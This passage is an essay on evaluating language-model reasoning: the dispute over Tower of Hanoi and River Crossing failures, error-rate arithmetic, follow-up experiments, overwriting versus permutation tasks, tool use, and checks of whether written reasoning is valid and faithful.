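The objection about output length is weaker. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, well beyond the point of collapse. Lawsen therefore argues that models stop before they run out of room, citing an output that ended "to avoid making this too long". An earlier version of the argument put the limit at about the point of collapse because it wrongly assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step.

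Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. Even so, the result shows that a model can write a program for the method and still be unable to work through the moves itself.

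In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reported that in the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40. A decision to save space would explain why a list of moves stops early, but not why it contains a wrong move that soon.

### How slips can look like a collapse

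DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If every move had to be right, a constant error rate of 0.67% per move would produce that score. The same rate gives the following results for other sizes.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move looks like a sudden collapse when accuracy is plotted against the number of disks. If the models already knew the algorithm and made mistakes in carrying it out, that would also explain why giving them the algorithm didn't help.

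Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token. The model then failed completely at eight disks. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but a model can make slips without randomness.

A constant error rate doesn't explain all of these results. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. In River Crossing with three pairs, it made only about four of the 11 crossings correctly, too few for rare errors to explain the failure.

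A solver can do the Tower of Hanoi without tracking the state of the puzzle, because the number of a move is enough to find it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives models the rule for doing this. Written in binary, move 12 is 1100. The last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk goes round the pegs in a fixed direction, and this one has moved once before, at move 4, so the solver can also work out which pegs it moves between. The test asks for only the first 30 moves of a ten-disk puzzle, so output length isn't a problem.

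### What the later experiments found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which kept each answer short. It still failed at about eight disks, which is further evidence that output length doesn't fully explain the failures.

On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, there is a simple routine: one pair ferries the others across, one pair at a time. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but they are all alike, and nobody is separated from their agent. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when the solver chooses them.

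In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) used a program to hold the state of the Hanoi puzzle, block illegal moves and show the result of each legal one, so the model didn't have to track the state itself. The performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 collapsed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often went in loops. So the models chose moves badly even when they could see where every disk was. The experiment covered one puzzle with a single run per condition, and it doesn't support the paper's broader claim that apparent reasoning is mostly the repetition of likely patterns.

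Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, supplied the strategy, so the model only had to execute it. They gave each move to a fresh model call that saw only the current state. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move, low enough for repeated votes to correct. In Checker Jumping, most moves were nearly error-free, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting doesn't help on those moves, because the wrong move wins the vote.

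The hard moves differed from model to model, so their difficulty didn't come from the puzzle alone. When o4-mini could look eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, it solved puzzles with 13 pieces of each colour, which take 195 moves. Without the lookahead, it failed on puzzles with more than 11 pieces of each colour. A long solution can therefore fail because of one particular step, in which case its length does little to explain the failure.

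*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) went further in dividing the task into single moves and completed a Hanoi solution of more than a million moves. This shows that language models can take part in long exact procedures. But a surrounding program passed the state from call to call, so the result isn't evidence that a model can keep track of the state itself. The models that solved all of Lee's 1,000-swap documents in their own written reasoning are better evidence of that ability.

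Apart from the impossible crossings, the failures of 2025 were real, but they had several causes, none of which amounts to an inability to reason. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, which sides with the Apple researchers, concedes that many people also fail with eight disks. Sean Goedecke, quoted in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, objects that the puzzles require following an algorithm more than the kind of reasoning used in mathematics. His objection makes the dispute about how to define reasoning, which more puzzle scores cannot settle.

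### What overwriting tasks are good for

Tasks in which the last write decides the answer test whether a solver can judge relevance. Permutation lists don't test this, even though they look much harder, because every swap in them matters. A doctor looking for a patient's current dose, or a clerk looking for a customer's latest address, has to find the few entries that still count and ignore the rest.

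Mathematical reasoning seems to involve similar judgements. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) removed sentences from the written reasoning of five models for as long as the models could still reach the right answer. On average, 18% to 31% of the sentences were enough.

Failure is also easier to interpret on an overwriting task, because mistakes don't build up and the solver has almost nothing to calculate. If a model reports an old blood pressure reading as the current one, it probably either didn't find the latest entry or didn't recognise it as a replacement. A wrong answer after 1,000 swaps could have many more causes.

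Success is harder to interpret, because a model could score well by reading only the end of the list. To test whether a model can search a long record, an evaluator should vary how far the entry that determines the answer is from the end, and include later entries that resemble it but concern something else.

Overwriting may be closer to how a careful person organises long work. Cai and colleagues distinguish updates that shrink earlier errors from updates that enlarge them, and a reset is the extreme case of shrinking. Someone who rereads the source document every hour is deliberately adding resets, and a designer of AI agents can build them in too.

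### Whether to leave tracking to code

A short program can follow a list of swaps without a mistake, so one could reasonably conclude that exact tracking is an artificial skill for a language model, like long division for someone with a calculator.

Shojaee and colleagues compare their ban on tools to a mathematics exam in which students integrate by hand so that the teacher, who already has the answer, can see whether they understand. They add that a model that can't perform steps reliably can hardly write complex code, but the available results contradict this. The models Lawsen tested wrote correct programs for puzzles they couldn't solve by hand, and GPT-6 models that failed on StateBench's swaps solved most of them once they could run code. For the exam analogy to hold, skill at manual execution must predict some other ability, and the dispute has produced little evidence that it does.

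A better defence of tracking is that code needs a parser, and someone has to decide beforehand what the parser should record. This is easy for a list of room swaps. But suppose an office manager writes, "If Dana takes the Tuesday slot, Omar can have back the room he had before the move." A program that stored only current rooms could not look up Omar's earlier one. Much of an agent's work consists of messages like this, where it becomes clear only later which information matters. Pushkin and Abbé name refactoring programs and translating proofs into formal language as other work where small execution errors compound.

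Models that depend on a tool also do poorly when it is missing. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) let Qwen3 models run code on one step of a long problem, then disabled code execution for the next. Although the models could still see the history, they got between 0% and 0.4% of the next steps right, no better than guessing.

This defence establishes that agents sometimes have to carry state themselves, but not that scores on swap lists predict how well they do it, because a parser can handle a swap list in a fixed format. A model that scores poorly on swap lists may also struggle with longer informal records, but even a perfect score doesn't show whether it would recognise an update in an ambiguous email.

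### Looking beyond the final answer

An evaluator can close some of these gaps by examining how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* proposes checking whether the model's written working is *valid*, meaning each step is correct, and *faithful*, meaning it reflects what the model relied on. Permutation tasks make validity easy to check, since a program can compare every written arrangement with the true one.

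Such checks are also useful where the solver chooses its own steps. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined replays of two models in unfamiliar games whose rules they had to discover. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but didn't commit to it. These two kinds of failure look the same in the score, but they would need different remedies.

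To test faithfulness, the evaluator changes a written step and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the written step, or it may have corrected the error later. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models mostly recover from such changes, though their reasoning becomes less efficient. The evaluator therefore has to read what follows the altered step as well as the answer.

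Deletion tests can also mark a step as unimportant even though the model needed it earlier. In a list of running arrangements, a model needs the arrangement after line 49 to write the one after line 50, but once it has written line 50, it no longer needs line 49. Nikankin and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring that the model still be likely to write the text that remains after a deletion.

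Probes of the models' internal activity predicted which sentences mattered at least 80% of the time, while a strong language model that read only the text was right at most 60% of the time, so the activity contained information that the text didn't make apparent. To find out whether a model uses such information, researchers have to change the activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes doing this in the card game Hanabi, in which players must infer what others know. Researchers would alter a model's representation of another player's belief during the game and see whether its next move changed accordingly.

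This work needs model weights, which companies rarely share for their leading models. It may still become more necessary, because checking a model's text reveals less when the model does more of its computation outside that text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do this.

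| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High score on invertible updates | The solver used every line on nearly every list | Which algorithm it used, and whether it can choose steps or interpret ordinary prose |
| Low score on invertible updates | The solver is unreliable at that length and in that format | Whether the cause was a slip, an output limit, the wording or a decision to stop |
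| High score on overwriting updates | The solver finds the entry that counts, or looks where it usually is | Whether it can carry a state through a long chain |
| Low score on overwriting updates | The solver has trouble finding or interpreting the entry that counts | Whether it could follow a chain in which every line matters |
| High score on a puzzle with free choice of steps | The solver can produce a valid solution | Whether it searched for the solution or knew a routine |
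| Low score on such a puzzle | The solver didn't complete a valid solution | Whether it chose badly, lost track or stopped early |
| Check of each written step | Where the first mistake occurs | Whether the answer came from the written steps |
| Change to a written step | Whether the answer follows the change | Whether an unchanged answer means that the model ignored the step or repaired it |
| Change to internal activity | Whether the model uses a particular piece of stored information | Whether it works the same way on other tasks |
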